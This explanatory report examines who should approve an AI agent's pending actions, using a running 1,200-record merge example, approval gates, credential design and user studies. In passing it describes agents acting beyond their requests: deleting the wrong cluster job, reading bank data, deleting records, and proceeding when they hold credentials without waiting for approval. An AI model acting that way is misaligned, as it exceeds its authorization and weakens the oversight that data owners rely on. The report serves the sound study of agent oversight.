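# Choosing who approves an AI agent's pending action in enterprise workflows

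## What a pending agent action is and who could approve it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts in other software, for example by searching a customer database, sending an email or issuing a refund. One common safeguard lets the agent read freely but requires a person to approve consequential steps. A *pending action* is a consequential step that the agent has prepared but may not take until it is approved. The *approver* is the person who approves or rejects it.

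Someone has to choose who approves an agent's pending action. The request can go to the *requester*, whose instruction led the agent to propose the action, or to the requester's manager. It can also go to the *resource owner*, the person or team responsible for the data or system that the action would change or disclose, or into an *approval queue*, a shared list from which any eligible member of a group may take a request and decide it. No study appears to compare these four routes directly. The evidence is piecemeal and comes from agents, older kinds of approval work, and theory.

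A good approver for a given action knows enough to judge it and has the authority to permit it. A person can easily meet one of these requirements but not the other.

### The example: 1,200 customer records

Suppose an account manager asks an agent to merge 1,200 duplicate customer records. The merge can't be undone, because once two records are combined, nobody can reliably tell which phone number or order history belonged to which. Her permissions cover 300 of the records. Other sales teams hold the remaining 900, and a data team owns the customer database. The agent works through its own account, which can reach all 1,200.

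Some of the "duplicates" may not be duplicates, because two branches of one firm can share a name and switchboard number but have separate contracts.

### From proposal to execution

The merge starts as a tool call, which is the name of an operation plus its parameters (here, a merge function and a list of records). Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe what happens next in a working system, a work-order management product with 85 tools that agents can call. Every call passes through a fixed series of checks. The software first checks that the parameters have the right form, then that the role behind the call may use this tool at all, then that the objects lie within that role's scope. A store manager, for instance, can search tickets only for her own stores. After that the software computes a risk level:

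$$r_{\text{final}} = \text{clamp}\Big(r_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \delta_i,\ 0,\ 3\Big)$$

The tool's registration sets the base level at 0 for low, 1 for medium, 2 for high or 3 for critical. Each $\delta_i$ adjusts that level for the particular call. A call that affects more than ten entities adds one level, a batch of more than five items adds one, and an action with no undo path adds one. A call on a single entity subtracts one. Any call that ends at 2 or above needs approval.

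Under these rules, the customer merge would reach "critical" even if its builder had registered the merge tool as low risk, because all three additions apply to it. An irreversible merge of eleven records would also reach "critical". The score is enough to stop the call, but it doesn't distinguish eleven records from 1,200, so the approver has to notice the difference.

Once the gate blocks an action, the system saves a snapshot of the tool name, the parameters, the risk assessment and the *resolved entities*, meaning the specific records the agent's search found for a loose phrase like "the duplicates". It sends a request to the designated approver and gives the agent a reference number so it can continue with other work. If the approver agrees, the system reloads the snapshot and resumes where it stopped, with the same parameters. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal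 and the reasons for it, which it can pass on to the requester.

Pan and Hou report that 20 of the 85 tools require approval. Over four weeks and 1,247 calls that would change something, they found that the software raised the risk level needlessly 23 times, a little under 2%. This figure comes from one company's system and measures only over-caution, not how many risky calls went through or how well the approvers judged the calls that were stopped.

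A request can also go unanswered. Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes sample code for an expense request that expires after seven days. Other samples on the page send a reminder after four hours and escalate to a manager after 24 hours. Escalation changes the approver. If the data team is busy on Monday, a request meant for people who know the database may go to someone on Tuesday who doesn't know it.

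Delay causes a second problem, which a saved snapshot does not fix. The parameters stay the same, but the records they point to may change between request and approval. For example, another sales team might sign a new contract under one of the entries due for removal. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a workflow can outlast the conditions under which someone approved an action. A queued message, for instance, can become invalid if the contact changes or someone withdraws the approval.

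In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic worry that the approval may not control the action at all. Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub (a service where programmers store and review code) typically also held the login token that put the change into effect. Now the agent process may hold the token while a human reviews the change somewhere else, and then nothing technical prevents the agent from going ahead without an answer. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" is not much help, since it does not identify what Alice saw.

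Bindschaedler and colleagues propose taking the credential away from the agent and giving it to a small separate component, which carries out the action only if it finds a valid approval record. The record must match the exact item reviewed, the policy in force at the time and the path the workflow took. The rule for each gate also states which capability the reviewer must have. They tested the design on synthetic workflow plans and by replaying 271,035 recorded decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. They present this as evidence of feasibility and do not claim that the design beats a live approval system. None of the recorded datasets included proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the replay could not show whether the right person had decided.

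### Permission, grant and approval

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between permissions, grants and approvals, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *permission* is a policy unit that allows one specific operation or access, such as letting the account manager edit this record. A *grant* delegates part of a user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

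That last definition covers two different acts. When the account manager approves the merge of her own 300 records, she confirms an action she already had the power to delegate. To approve the merge of the other 900, she would have to expand the grant, but a grant delegates part of the user's own authority, and she has none over those records. The agent's account can still reach them. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish what an agent's tools allow it to do from what it is authorized to do.

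The *builder* configured the agent, its tools and its approval settings. The account manager may never have met the builder, but the builder's choices determine whether her request stops and where it goes. In the two examples here, the settings specify when the agent must stop, but someone else has to work out whom to ask. In Cloudflare's sample code, a developer marks a tool as needing approval by setting a single value to "true". In Pan and Hou's design, the request goes to designated approvers according to the tool's permission policy, but the policy in their printed template has only two fields, capability and scope of objects, and neither names a person.

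One person can fill several of these roles. The account manager might have built the agent, made the request and then been asked to approve it, unless company rules forbid that combination.

### What an approver has to know, and what authority adds

The knowledge test is similar to an existing account, by philosophers and psychologists, of human oversight of AI in general. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they define a person as effective at oversight if and only if four conditions hold.

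- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what they call a pseudo-option. So is a "reject" button when the agent holds the credential and can proceed anyway.
- *Epistemic access*: the person has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.
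- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that attention wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due weight for other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the case of an HR manager who must guard against unfair AI recommendations and also invite only the strongest candidates, two duties that can pull against each other.

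Epistemic access is the general form of the knowledge test. For a pending action, the approver needs to know what the requester intended, what the action will actually do, and whether an action like this is normal for the system it affects. Different people tend to know each of these. The account manager knows that she wanted a tidier list before a mailing, but she may not know that merges in the database usually involve five records at a time. The data team would notice an unusual merge at once.

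Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge rather than perfect knowledge, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They argue from concepts and existing research and ran no experiment of their own. A company can therefore use their conditions to decide what to look for, but not to predict which approver will catch more bad merges.

Their list does not include authority, in the sense of a right to approve the action. Someone can understand the merge perfectly and have a working button, yet have no right to alter another team's records. The omission makes sense because they start from reducing risk, which mostly means stopping or correcting things. Almost anyone may reasonably stop a merge that looks wrong, since the records stay as they were. But approving the merge changes records that belong to someone, so the approver needs the right to change them.

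Authority also includes answering for the result, which connects the two tests. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for mitigating a risk only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By that account, a manager who approves 1,200 merges without any way of judging them would be named in the log but have no real responsibility for the outcome. This seems right if the request showed only a title and a button, but too lenient if the manager could have opened the list and didn't, since most people would blame them for not looking. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. They add that an organization has to assign people to oversight, train them and say who is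 responsible for what.

The remaining conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend more on the individual and the workload than on the route. They still have some bearing on the choice of route, since a requester has an obvious stake in seeing the job finished.

### Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act

European law already requires human overseers to have both knowledge and authority, though for a narrower class of systems than most office agents. Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to *deployers*, roughly the organizations that use an AI system in their work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign human oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The paragraph does not define these terms or specify whether oversight should go to a requester, a manager, a data owner or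 a queue. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

The duty covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used in certain regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and AI intended for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex III would cover an agent that screens job applicants. It does not list tidying up sales records, so Article 26(2) imposes no obligation in the running example and is used here only as a benchmark.

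Adding an approver does not take an AI system out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal commentary on the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Under the draft, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system. The guidelines may still change before the Commission adopts them.

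The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

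### The four routes applied to the merge

The table applies both tests to the 1,200 records. Its entries follow from the roles described above, and a real company would have to check them against its own rules.

| Approver | Would know | Could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager (requester) | What she intended, and which of her own 300 records are true duplicates; little about the other 900 | Changes to her 300 records |
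| Her manager | Whether the clean-up suits the team's work; probably not the individual records or the workings of the database | Changes to records within the manager's own remit, which need not include other teams' 900 |
| Data team (resource owner) | What a merge does to the database, and whether 1,200 at once is normal; not why she wants it or whether two similar entries are one customer | The change to the database, perhaps subject to agreement from the teams that hold the records |
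| Shared queue | Whatever the member who takes the request happens to know | Whatever the company has authorized that member to permit |

No single row clearly passes both tests for all 1,200 records. The sales teams that hold the other 900 are best placed to say whether two of those records describe the same customer, but the teams see the request only if the company counts them as owners of their records or makes them eligible to decide requests in the queue.

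## Whose permissions the agent uses and what an approver can authorize

When an agent calls the customer database, the database checks the account behind the call, not who clicked "approve". The account manager's approval could therefore release changes to 300 records or to all 1,200, depending on whether the agent uses her account, its own account, or permissions it borrows from her for one action.

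### The requester's account

Employees can build and share agents inside ChatGPT. The builder chooses how an agent signs in to each app, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. One option is an *end-user account*, where each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves. ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests such as IT support, calls a similar arrangement a *dynamic user* and makes it the default, according to its documentation page *Implement access control in AI agents* (updated September 2026).

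ServiceNow's software makes two separate checks. An access control list determines whether the account manager may start the agent. If she may, the agent runs with her roles, which determine what it can read and change. ServiceNow warns that people often assume the access control list also limits what the agent does once it is running.

The agent could instead run the merge with the account manager's own account. If she can't see other teams' records, the agent never finds the other 900, and the pending action covers only her 300. If she can see them but not edit them, the agent may still propose all 1,200, but the database will reject the changes to the 900. Depending on how the merge operation was written, either her 300 will still be merged or the whole batch will fail. In all of these cases, her approval can't authorize a change she couldn't have made by hand.

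This arrangement settles most of the authority question before anyone sees a prompt, but not whether she knows enough to judge the merge.

It can also give the agent too much power. If a sales director with access to every team's records makes the same request, the agent gets that access too. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls it naive to let each agent inherit the full authority of the person who started the work. This violates *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

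ServiceNow's remedy is to let the builder list the roles that an agent may inherit. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, from September 2025, uses the name *role masking* for this, and the newer page uses *role filtering*. The agent gets only the roles that appear both on the builder's list and among the requester's own:

$$\text{agent's roles} = \text{requester's roles} \cap \text{roles the builder allows}$$

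For example, a mask could block the director's agent from payroll. A mask can only remove access, so it could not give the account manager's agent the other 900 records.

### An agent-owned account

The builder can instead give the agent a connection that everyone who runs it shares. OpenAI calls this an *agent-owned account*. ServiceNow's version is an *AI user*, an identity whose roles stay the same whoever starts the agent. ServiceNow says a builder might want one when a task needs higher privileges than the requester has. Such a task fails when the agent runs as a dynamic user but succeeds when it runs as an AI user.

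The account manager types the same request and gets the same prompt, but this time the merge runs under the agent's account, which can edit all 1,200 records. When she approves, the agent changes 900 records that she could not have changed herself, although no software has malfunctioned and nobody has altered her permissions.

In ServiceNow, the effect can carry through a chain of agents. According to ServiceNow, the software checks the account manager's roles when she starts the first agent. When that agent calls another component, the software checks the identity the first agent runs as. If the first agent runs as an AI user, the second check uses the AI user's roles instead of the account manager's.

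The place where people use an agent sometimes determines whose account it uses. OpenAI requires all of an agent's app connections to use shared authentication before the agent can work in Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that this is because Slack can't pause a run to authenticate each person who calls the agent. Runs in Slack therefore generally rely on connections that the agent owns or that its builder configured.

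A builder bringing an existing agent into Slack may therefore have to replace its end-user connections with a shared one. The agent that could merge 300 records for the account manager can then merge whatever the shared connection allows. The builder can also set the agent to respond to every message in a channel, in which case anyone who can post there may become a requester.

By default, OpenAI sets actions that write to an app to "Always ask", though a builder may be able to change this to "Never ask" for some apps. The default ensures that somebody sees a prompt, but OpenAI does not specify in its help page or security overview who may answer a prompt that arises in a Slack channel. If the account manager may answer it, she can approve changes to the other teams' records.

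The risk is greater when the shared connection is the builder's own account. OpenAI warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to read data or take actions "as the creator". If a member of the data team built the merge agent this way, the database might record the merge under that person's name, even though the account manager requested and approved it.

OpenAI recommends using a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and limiting it to the access the agent needs. The merge then no longer appears under the builder's name. But an agent that serves every sales team needs access to every team's records, so even a limited service account may reach all 1,200.

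Builders can restrict the agent's actions further using OpenAI's action constraints. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent can send email only to addresses at a specific domain. If the database connection supported a similar rule, the builder could limit merges to one team's records. A constraint limits what the agent can ask an app to do but does not filter the data the app returns.

### The confused deputy problem

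The problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

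Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions because the customer was running it, and it had its own permission to write in the home directory. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which permission the operating system should apply to each write. This is the *confused deputy problem*, in which a program with wide permissions uses them on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

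An approval prompt probably wouldn't have saved the billing file. If the operating system had asked the customer to confirm the file name, the customer, who had just typed it, would presumably have said yes despite having no right to overwrite the file. Similarly, when the account manager approves a merge that runs under an agent-owned account, the approval comes from someone who has no right to perform the merge.

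The obvious fixes did not work well. Preventing the compiler from writing outside the customer's own directory would block legitimate uses. If programmers blocked only the billing file, they would have to update the compiler whenever someone added another sensitive file. Tymshare's staff added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but they soon found that some applications needed more than two.

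Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and authorize its use. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. A customer with no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler. In the merge, the account manager could pass capabilities for only her 300 records to the agent.

An agent with only an agent-owned account is in one respect worse off than the compiler, because it never receives the account manager's narrower permissions for the database. The compiler had the customer's permissions and could have used them if it had been able to choose.

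Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a rule for agents that ties access back to a person. An agent $a$ may use permission $r$ on a resource $o$ only if

$$a \in S(o) \cap D_r(o)$$

Here $S(o)$ contains the agents with an active session in the part of the organization the resource belongs to. $D_r(o)$ contains the agents given authority, directly or through other agents, by a person who holds permission $r$ on that resource. If only the account manager has delegated to the merge agent, it can change her 300 records but not the other 900, which she has no permission to change.

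The rule has a gap when colleagues share an agent. As written, it requires that someone with permission has delegated to the agent, but not that this person made the current request. If every sales team delegated to the same merge agent, the agent could pass the check for all 1,200 records even when only the account manager made the request. A company could close the gap by giving each person's agent a separate identity. Ibrahim and Li support their framework with formal proofs and with speed tests on synthetic permission models, neither of which involves people making approval decisions.

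### Does the approver hold the permission?

These cases suggest a test for any approver: does this person hold the permission that the agent is about to use, or have delegated power over it? Write $R$ for the set of records that the action would change and $A$ for the set over which the approver passes the test. The approver can authorize the whole action only if

$$R \subseteq A$$

For the merge, $R$ contains 1,200 records and the account manager's $A$ contains only 300 of them, so she fails the test for the other 900. The database enforces this limit if the agent uses her account, but if the agent has its own account, nothing enforces it unless the company builds a check into the approval step.

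The words "or have delegated power over it" matter because companies often let people trigger changes they couldn't make directly. An employee who resets her own password through a company website usually can't edit the password database herself. The website can edit it, and the people responsible for the database have allowed every employee to use the website for this one purpose, so she is acting within her authority.

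An agent-owned account can be legitimate for the same reason. If the other sales teams and the data team agreed that any account manager could approve merges of records with the same tax number, the account manager would have delegated power over some of the 900, even though she still couldn't edit them by hand. A builder who switched the agent to an AI user just to clear an error message would not have given her that power, unless the company had authorized the builder to make such decisions for the teams.

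Conversely, a head of customer data may have the delegated authority to decide which records to merge but use a login that can only read them. That authority qualifies her to approve a merge, so software that checks only for editing rights would wrongly exclude her.

To apply the test, the company also has to know which account the agent will actually use. Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, reports a fault in a production AI platform that was supposed to keep a user's session within one workspace. When the software failed to tie the session to that workspace, it silently fell back to a wider login context, and later requests reached resources outside the user's intended limits. The engineers changed the software to reject a request if it couldn't tie the session to the workspace.

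This is one fault in one platform, and Tallam doesn't report how often such faults occur. It matters for approvals because an approver might agree to an action under an account with narrow permissions, and the software might then run it under an account with broad ones. An approval request could state which account the agent will use, and the system could block the action if that account changed.

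### Permissions borrowed from the approver

The approver can also supply the permission. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes how this works for an agent that diagnoses and repairs problems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each agent has a *managed identity*, an account that Azure creates for it. Before an action, the software goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the managed identity has the necessary permissions, and if so, the agent uses that identity.
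2. If not, the agent asks to use a person's permissions. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role, signed in with a work or school account, can agree.
3. The agent carries out the action with that person's permissions.
4. It then returns to its managed identity and does not keep the borrowed permissions.

Microsoft calls this borrowing of a person's permissions *on-behalf-of* access. In its example, an agent receives a request to scale an app (change its computing capacity). The agent's own identity can view the app but not change it, so the agent prompts for authorization and uses the administrator's credentials for that one operation.

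If the merge agent worked this way, its own account might have read-only access to the customer database. When it needed to merge records, it would ask the head of the data team, and the database would check that person's permissions. If the request went by mistake to a manager who could edit only 300 records, the database would refuse the rest. The company would learn of the mistake from an error message, while the 900 records were still intact.

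When an agent uses the approver's permissions, the system checks whether she has the authority to merge the records, but not whether she knows them. The agent also temporarily gains access to a powerful account, and unless that access is limited to this merge, it could do more than the approver intended.

Giving an agent more access can remove the step that tests the approver's authority, because the agent asks for a person's permissions only when its own are insufficient. Microsoft lets the customer create an agent at the "Reader" level, which can mostly only view resources, or at the "Privileged" level, which can also make changes to the kinds of resources it manages. A Privileged agent will need to borrow a person's permissions less often. Microsoft's separate approval settings may still make it wait for a yes or no, but the approver then doesn't supply the permission.

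### Asking a named person on another device

The person with the right permission may not be in the chat where the request began. *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*, or CIBA, is a standard way for software to ask that person for consent somewhere else, usually on a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the procedure. For the merge it would go as follows:

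1. The software behind the agent sends a request to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who people are and issues access tokens. The request must identify exactly one person, for example by email address.
2. The identity provider returns a reference number and an expiry time.
3. The provider contacts the head of the data team on her phone. She proves who she is and then agrees or refuses.
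4. If she agrees, the agent's software receives an access token, a digital pass that it can present to the database. If she refuses or the time runs out, it receives an error.

Fernandez and colleagues wrote the standard before companies began using language-model agents in this way. In each of their examples (a caller to a call centre, a customer at a bank counter and a shopper paying at a till), the person who consents is also the person being served. A tutorial by Auth0 (2025), a company that sells identity software, also applies the procedure to a second person. It builds an agent for an imaginary zoo where any employee can report an emergency but only a coordinator has permission to start the emergency protocol. The agent asks the coordinator through CIBA and, if she agrees, calls the zoo's system with a token that carries her permission.

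The zoo agent therefore passes the authority test by design. It is less certain that the coordinator will know what the emergency is. The tutorial describes a notification with details of the emergency, but its sample code sends the same message, "Emergency protocol triggered", whatever the employee reported.

The short message has a narrower purpose in the standard. Fernandez and colleagues call it a *binding message* and intend it to appear on both devices, so that someone paying at a till can check that the request on her phone is for that payment. The head of the data team can't compare the two messages unless the account manager tells her what is on the other screen.

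Auth0 limits the binding message to 64 characters. "Merge 1200 duplicate customer records, 900 held by other teams" takes up 62, leaving no room to list any of the records. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes an optional extension that sends structured details of the transaction, so the approver sees "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp" instead of a generic prompt. For the merge, those details could include the number of records each team holds, perhaps with a link to the full list.

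CIBA also needs protection against unwanted requests. Anyone who can trigger the procedure and knows an approver's email address could send her repeated prompts. Fernandez and colleagues offer an optional *user code*, a secret that the approver must supply before the request goes out. This works when the person who starts the procedure is also the one who consents. In the merge, the account manager would need the data-team head's secret, and sharing it would defeat its purpose. The company would need another way to restrict who can send requests.

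A CIBA request must identify one person, so something else has to choose a member of a shared queue before the request is sent. CIBA also doesn't verify that the company has chosen the right person. In the zoo example, the developer puts the coordinator's user ID in a configuration file, and the agent will keep asking her until someone edits that file.

### Scheduled runs

Suppose the account manager sets the merge agent to run every Sunday at 2 a.m. She gave the instruction, so she is still the requester, but she isn't there to answer a prompt. A few months later she may have moved to another team and lost access to her original 300 records.

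In ServiceNow, a dynamic user normally takes on the identity of the person who started the agent. According to ServiceNow, an agent with an automated trigger runs in a system session with no individual user behind it. Role masking still limits the agent, but the session does not carry the requester's permissions, so an approver can no longer check whether she could have made the change herself.

OpenAI lets builders schedule agents or have another program start them, but its help page does not specify who answers approval prompts in those runs. Microsoft uses the same steps for scheduled runs and live conversations. If the agent's own identity lacks a permission, the agent asks an administrator for it, so the action has an approver even when nobody is waiting for the result.

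Tallam compares three times when the software could check permissions: when a workflow starts, each time it accesses data, and before it delivers the result. A check at the start is simple but misses later changes, such as the head of the data team leaving her job while the merge waits. Tallam favours checking at each access but notes that a workflow may then fail halfway and have to be partly undone. A merge can't be undone, so it would be safer to check the permissions for all 1,200 records immediately before the first one changes.

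A phone prompt would work poorly for the Sunday run, which starts at 2 a.m. Auth0 lets a CIBA request stay open for at most 300 seconds, so a request sent at the start of the run would expire at 2:05. The agent could prepare the list overnight and ask for approval on Monday morning.

Alternatively, the people who hold the authority could approve actions in advance. Ibrahim and Li describe *scoped* delegation, which covers only certain actions or resources, and *temporal* delegation, which expires. The sales teams and the data team might together allow the agent to merge up to 50 records with matching tax numbers each Sunday until the end of the year. They wouldn't see the individual records, so they would have to rely on these limits instead of judging each merge. A run that found 1,200 candidates would exceed the limit and have to wait for people who could permit it.

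## What the requesting user can judge and what they miss

Agents that stop for approval usually ask the person using them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 have users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. In a chat window or a coding tool, the user is normally also the requester. For example, an account manager types "merge the duplicate customers" and, a minute later, answers the approval prompt in the same window.

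What the account manager sees depends on the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval by default before every file write and every Bash command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A programmer can often read such a command. An equivalent request for the merge would show a function name and 1,200 record numbers, which would tell her very little.

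In ChatGPT's workspace agents, the builder's settings determine when an approval prompt appears. In Claude Code, much of this is up to the requester. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. When a requester switches the prompts off, the action runs without going to another approver.

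Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode". A *classifier*, here a language model that decides whether to block an action, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Much of the evidence below comes from Claude Code, and many of its users therefore no longer approve each step unless they choose to.

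### The case for asking the requester

The person who gave an instruction can fill in what it leaves out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent mishaps, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user would probably have spotted the wrong name in an approval prompt, but the user's manager would have had to ask which job was meant.

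Sometimes an agent runs into a choice that the requester hasn't yet considered and that only she can make. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets for four visits. The aquarium charged a different price each day, and the three participants who noticed favored different calculations: the average, the maximum or weekend prices only.

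Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can recover information the user never supplied. They are comparing users with automated checks, but the same limit applies to a manager or database owner until someone explains the request. They also treat the wide use of human approval as evidence that it is more reliable than automation. It may be widely used for a simpler reason, which is that the software already has the user's identity, while someone would have to specify who owns the customer database.

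Requesters can also answer quickly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or rejected a simulated assistant's actions one at a time. They spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. By contrast, Cloudflare's sample code waits four hours before sending an approver a reminder. But requesters are quick only while they are watching, and eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running and do something else.

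### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's work only appears to meet the request. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

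In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks. The researchers then showed participants how their solutions had performed, and participants fixed the defect in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. Both the feedback and practice may have helped. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, and success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

In the easiest task, which involved billing, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

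Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they had the evidence on screen and misread it. They recognized the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means, for a total of 28. An approver only has to recognize a problem, not repair it, so counting recognized defects instead of fixed ones would raise the total to at most 32 of 71.

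Professionals did no better with a subtler error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent. The task, taken from a real hiring assessment, was to predict which employees will leave. The written brief stated that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to make up a "left the company" label from certain columns and then predict it from the same columns. The model scored around 90% accuracy or higher without having learned anything about who leaves.

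Ma and colleagues report that 7 of 9 novices (78%) and 4 of 6 experts (67%) failed to notice this error. These percentages understate the miss rate because the totals include four people whose models didn't have the error. All 11 people whose models had it missed it. Two experts, both data scientists, recognized the danger or explicitly avoided it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study involved more everyday work. Participants ran three web tasks at once, and the researchers checked the results of every finished attempt. One of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

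These rates don't transfer directly to a pending action. People checking finished code can run it and see what happens, but nobody can test an irreversible merge on the live records first. But a prompt about one action may contain much less to check than a whole program.

### Expertise, confidence and plausible explanations

Participants with more programming skill resolved more silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a heavy user of the merge agent is a good judge of merges.

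Requesters also have to apply their expertise. Ma and colleagues asked participants afterwards how their models worked, and the experts' answers earned an average of 51% of the available points, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the job to three further agents and run out of time before reviewing the result. Requesters who delegate work because it is outside their field have even less expertise to draw on.

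Asking requesters how confident they are won't identify the weak approvals. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants missed a silent defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In Ma and colleagues' study, people who trusted agents more were more confident in the output, but their work was no better.

The difference in time spent was clearer. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself, so requiring approvers to wait longer before clicking might achieve nothing.

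A plausible account of an agent's work can make the user's judgment of it worse. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people web tasks that an agent had completed, presented in three formats. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants identified it as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so these figures don't reliably rank the formats. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

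The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and tested it on twelve new people. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a group that size. With the new interface, participants who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271. Those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

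The checklist repeated the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green check mark beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence. A merge prompt that displayed "1,200 duplicates confirmed" with a check mark could have the same effect.

### Actions the requester never asked for

Yan's experiment is closer to a real approval prompt, because participants decided before the assistant acted. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a scripted day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were *overreach*, actions beyond those goals, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the travel budget.

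The 34 people who decided every action individually approved 40% of their overreach prompts (96 of 238) and 94% of the required actions, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. Thirty of them allowed an overreaching call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was traveling. The other five overreach actions, which included permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages, each got 11 or 12 approvals.

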